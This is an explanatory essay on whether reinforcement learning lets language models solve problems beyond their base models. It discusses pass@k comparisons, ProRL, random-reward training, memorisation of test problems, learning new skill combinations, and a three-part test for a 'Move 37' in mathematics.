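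The proof came from Cogentic, a system that coordinates many agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided it and also used a second system, Aletheia 2, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Moshkov and colleagues describe the original Aletheia as a loop in which one agent writes a proof, another checks it and a third revises it. 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that Cogentic also translated the work's main theorems into Lean from start to finish.

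None of these accounts of the May, August, September, November and December results describes an AlphaGo-style tree search. A team of agents could still be searching in a broader sense. If the agents try different approaches, report what they find and switch to the most promising ones, the team meets the four conditions for a search, even though no program counts visits or averages values.

### What the comparison can settle

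The olympiad scores alone are weak evidence about which method is better. The problems change every year, and the score needed for gold was 29 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 again in 2026. The underlying language models also improved greatly over those two years. The difference between several days and four and a half hours is also less informative than it looks, because it measures time rather than computation. Nvidia's run used about 4,800 processor-hours across two sessions, equivalent to more than 500 advanced processors running throughout.

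AlphaProof wrote proofs in a formal language, Lean, and found them with a tree search. Deep Think won its gold medal without a formal language, and its published method includes no tree search, so its success couldn't show which of the two was unnecessary. Later experiments with h1 kept Lean but dropped the tree search, and still proved every problem of the 2026 olympiad. Formal checking is therefore useful without AlphaGo's search, and a strong model can reach this level without tree search whether or not it writes in a formal language.

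Tree search may still have been useful in 2024, when language models were much weaker, and it may be useful now. To measure its value, researchers would have to train the same base model with and without tree search, using equal computation, and test both versions on the same problems. DeepSearch came close, but only with a very small model. No one has published such a comparison for a model strong enough to prove research theorems. The companies also haven't published how they trained the internal models behind the 2026 results, so tree search may have supplied some of the training data even if the finished models work without it.

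## Whether training goes beyond what the model could already do

AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its training used no human games, so everything it learned about playing well came from self-play.

Despite its name, DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already learned from huge amounts of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, according to *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*. Reinforcement learning then raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to more than 70% with a single attempt per problem. This training may have taught the model new ways to reason, or it may have made the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The same essay cites tests in which base models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama already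 corrected their own mistakes, and reinforcement learning only made them do so more often. The networks that learned from zero data are closer to AlphaGo Zero's starting point, but they have learned only general patterns.

Surpassing the base model is also different from surpassing human ability. If training made a model's rarest good ideas common, the model might outperform every human without writing anything its base model couldn't have written. Most experiments test only the base model's limits, because researchers can measure those by sampling.

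### What many attempts reveal

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time can already solve it, though it will usually fail on a single attempt. In 256 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^256 = 99.4%.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. In a hypothetical example, a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises one rate to 80% and lowers the other to zero.

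| | Problem A | Problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

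On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Results were similar for programming and for problems with pictures. In one group of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not.

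Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-weight model themselves with GRPO and tested it on competition problems held back from training.

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The early losses are too small to mean much. Three of the six algorithms Yue and colleagues tried were level with the base model or slightly ahead of it at 256 attempts, and the decline under GRPO became clear only with longer training. By contrast, imitating a stronger model can give a model ideas it wouldn't have produced itself. A Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

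Yue and colleagues attribute the difference from AlphaGo Zero to the size of the space a language model has to explore. Training relies on the base model to produce sensible attempts, but this also limits exploration, because attempts far from what the base model would usually produce are mostly nonsense and get no reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that the model learns nothing from the problems that most need new reasoning, because every attempt at them fails.

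Many failed attempts don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, though. After 1,024 failures, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%. A language model gives every token some probability, so it could write any solution if it had unlimited attempts. "Beyond the base model" therefore means beyond what the base model produces in some practical number of attempts.

### Training for longer

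Nvidia responded to such findings with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Nvidia's technical report, describes about 16,000 processor-hours of training on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Like many such methods, ProRL penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. Nvidia periodically replaced that copy with a more recent one, so the model could keep moving away from its starting point. Scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

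Nvidia concluded that longer training could extend what a model can solve. But Nvidia's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* acknowledges that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes began to fall. The starting point was also unusual, a small model that had already learned from R1's solutions, so the results compare two reasoning models rather than a reasoning model with its base model.

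*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the released ProRL models on about 3,400 questions, with at least 1,024 attempts at each. Several of ProRL's developers took part in the study. The effects of training differed greatly between two of the puzzles.

| Puzzle | Attempts | Starting model | After ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Colouring a graph | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
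| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Chance alone would produce some gains and some losses, but it is very unlikely to produce more than three times as many losses as gains. Longer training did extend what the model could solve on a few tasks, including a graph-colouring puzzle with 20 points, where an earlier version stayed ahead of the starting model however many attempts the researchers allowed.

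For models with 14 billion weights, gains and losses were both small. Out of nearly 3,000 questions, one model became able to solve 16 more and lost the ability to solve 23. These models could already solve most of the questions before training, which left little room for gains, so the test can't show much about whether training adds anything.

### Lucky guesses

A right answer doesn't always come from sound reasoning. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Large values of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, could therefore make a base model look more capable than it is.

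Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, repeated the comparison with a stricter measure that requires both the answer and the reasoning to be correct. They tested Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, and used an 8-billion-weight model to judge each chain of thought several times. The base model again caught up when only the answer had to be correct. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024, but it had little or no advantage on MATH-500, another competition test and Minerva.

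This is a serious objection to the AIME results, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues checked some reasoning by hand on problems their base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and five of six in the AIME. The base models also caught up in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The judge in the stricter test can make mistakes too, and if it accepts even a small share of faulty solutions, a thousand attempts give it many chances to do so.

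Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning if such reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to reach the right answer. Suppose sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10%, and a model reasons soundly in one attempt out of five. The average reward is then 0.26. A sound attempt has an average advantage of +1.46, and a faulty one −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The proof assumes that the model already reasons soundly some of the time, so it can't explain how a model would learn reasoning it never produces.

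### New skills from old ones

Language models are usually trained on so much text that nobody can be sure what is new to them. Some researchers therefore use artificial tasks, in which they control what a model is trained on and test whether it can combine learned operations in new ways.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, the number puzzle from the experiments on written search. The researchers removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with longer puzzles built on that form. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights still learned to produce it. The base model could write such expressions, but almost never did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model when to use the pattern.

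*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar success with chains of functions, where each function's output is the next one's input. The models practised only on chains of three. After reinforcement learning, they did better on single functions and on unseen chains of up to eight than after imitation alone. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on triples from 40% to 69%. Accuracy was averaged over eight attempts, so the gain may reflect greater reliability on problems the model could already solve sometimes.

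*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) found no such discoveries. One model that had practised only single operations produced no correct program for any of 500 two-step tasks, with 512 attempts at each, and still couldn't combine two operations after reinforcement learning. Another model had seen 100 two-step examples and could already solve some of these tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its success by 2.1 points at 64 attempts, but this gain disappeared by 512 attempts, and there was no measurable gain on tasks with three or four steps.

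Differences in what the models could do before training probably explain much of the disagreement. The Countdown model could already write the necessary expressions, while the model that failed had never combined two operations, so it had no successes to learn from. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning can build new combinations if the model has mastered the parts, and otherwise only amplifies what the model can already do. A theoretical paper, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), proves that training can fail to produce even very simple combinations when the base model is poor.

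Training can also make surprisingly few changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems and compared its preferred next token with that of its trained version. They inserted the trained model's token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two differed and let the base model write the rest.

| Who chooses the tokens | Correct with 1 attempt |
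|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at 4% of positions | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

A single opening word accounted for about a third of the gain, which suggests that the base model needed a cue to start working carefully. But the later choices contributed more, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce their effect with fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait". A change at 4% of positions may still be important. In a 150-move Go game, that would be six moves, and a professional who corrected an amateur's six worst moves might well change the result.

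The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The trained model therefore no longer found some solutions that the base model could still find by occasionally using the trained model's output.

### Rewards handed out at random

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, it might work even when the rewards carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that didn't depend on whether its answers were right. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so only 7.7 points of that gain depended on the verifier. Rewards unrelated to correctness often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

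The paper's explanation involves GRPO's limit on how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, the gain from raising a token's probability from 0.01 stops at 0.012. A token at 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability can exceed 1. Over many random updates, this difference can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned by writing code without running it, and the share of its answers that did so rose from 65% to more than 90%.

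Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model's training data had included the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test published after the Qwen model's release, both models' completion rates were zero. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Training with random rewards brought no reliable improvement on these problems, while training with correct rewards steadily raised performance above the ceiling they had measured for the base model.

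Memorisation may not fully explain why uninformative rewards help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they also helped a Llama model, though only on two kinds of task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, describes a third explanation based on the strength of the starting model and considers the question open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to show how much a model is already close to being able to do.

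These findings weaken many earlier claims, because researchers often used Qwen models and MATH problems. A higher score after training doesn't show that a model learned from its rewards unless a run with random rewards scores clearly lower. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also found discrepancies between the starting scores reported in several reinforcement-learning papers and official or standardised results for the same models. Reporting too low a starting score makes the gain from training look larger than it was.

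Comparisons between two methods are safer, since memorised problems help both. For example, rStar-Math's scores on MATH may be too high because it used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but that alone wouldn't explain why search did better than best-of-N with the same model.

Memorisation also affects the pass@k dispute. A base model that has seen a problem may recall the answer in one of its 256 attempts, which makes it seem able to solve more problems than it can. The stricter comparison on the 2025 AIME therefore deserves extra weight, because that contest was held after the base model's training data ended. Memorisation can't fully explain the crossover, since Yue and colleagues also found it with Llama, which shows much less sign of having memorised MATH.

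### What would count as a Move 37

People often ask whether a language model has produced an idea comparable to AlphaGo's Move 37. The comparison would be precise if it required the idea to be improbable under the base model, found by training or search, and shown to be good by a reliable check.

Improbability is harder to define for text than for a move on a board. Almost any long passage is improbable word for word, so researchers have to consider the probability of the idea, however the model phrases it. They could estimate this by giving the base model the same problem thousands of times and counting the attempts that contain the idea.

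The condition shouldn't require that the base model could never produce the idea, because Move 37 would fail that test. AlphaGo's human-trained policy gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so 8,192 draws from that policy would include it 56% of the time. By the standards of the pass@k dispute, the move was arguably within the policy's reach. But AlphaGo needed search to pick it out, because the policy alone couldn't identify it as the draw to keep. A base model that finds the right answer once in thousands of attempts has a similar limitation when no verifier is available.

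| Case | Improbable beforehand | Found by training or search | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's play | Yes; it began at random | Both | By winning |
| ProRL's 48 newly solved questions | Yes; no success in at least 1,024 attempts | Training | Mostly by final answers |
| The missing pattern in Countdown | Yes, for the puzzles that needed it | Training | By arithmetic |
| AlphaEvolve's way to multiply matrices | Not measured | Search | By an automatic test |
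| Claude's use of theta lifts for the Riemann hypothesis | Not measured | By Claude, with a mathematician's guidance | In Lean |

The Countdown pattern satisfies all three conditions, and so do the ProRL questions if the correct answers weren't lucky guesses. But these are small puzzles that people already know how to solve. Move 37 surprised experts and helped AlphaGo win the game. The strange program that Hunter Lightman remembered from o1 was also surprising, but he didn't attribute it to insight.

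AlphaEvolve comes closer. Its language model alone would probably not have written the final program in one attempt, though this is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement. If the guess is right, AlphaEvolve found the program the way AlphaGo found Move 37, through a search that picked out something the network would rarely have proposed.

The theorems of 2026 went beyond human examples in one sense, since nobody had proved them before. The pass@k results don't contradict this, because they compare a trained model with its base model, not with human knowledge. They also come from models with at most 32 billion weights, and the companies behind the theorems haven't published similar tests of their own systems. It is therefore unknown whether reinforcement learning gave Claude the idea of using theta lifts or only made it better at finding and developing an idea that its base model would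 occasionally have had.

Anthropic could test this directly by giving Claude's base model the state of the work just before the suggestion, sampling thousands of continuations, and having mathematicians or another model look for the same idea. If the idea appeared once in a hundred attempts, training would mainly have made a rare idea easier to reach. If it never appeared in 10,000 attempts but the trained model proposed it regularly, the case would meet the first condition at least as well as Move 37 did.
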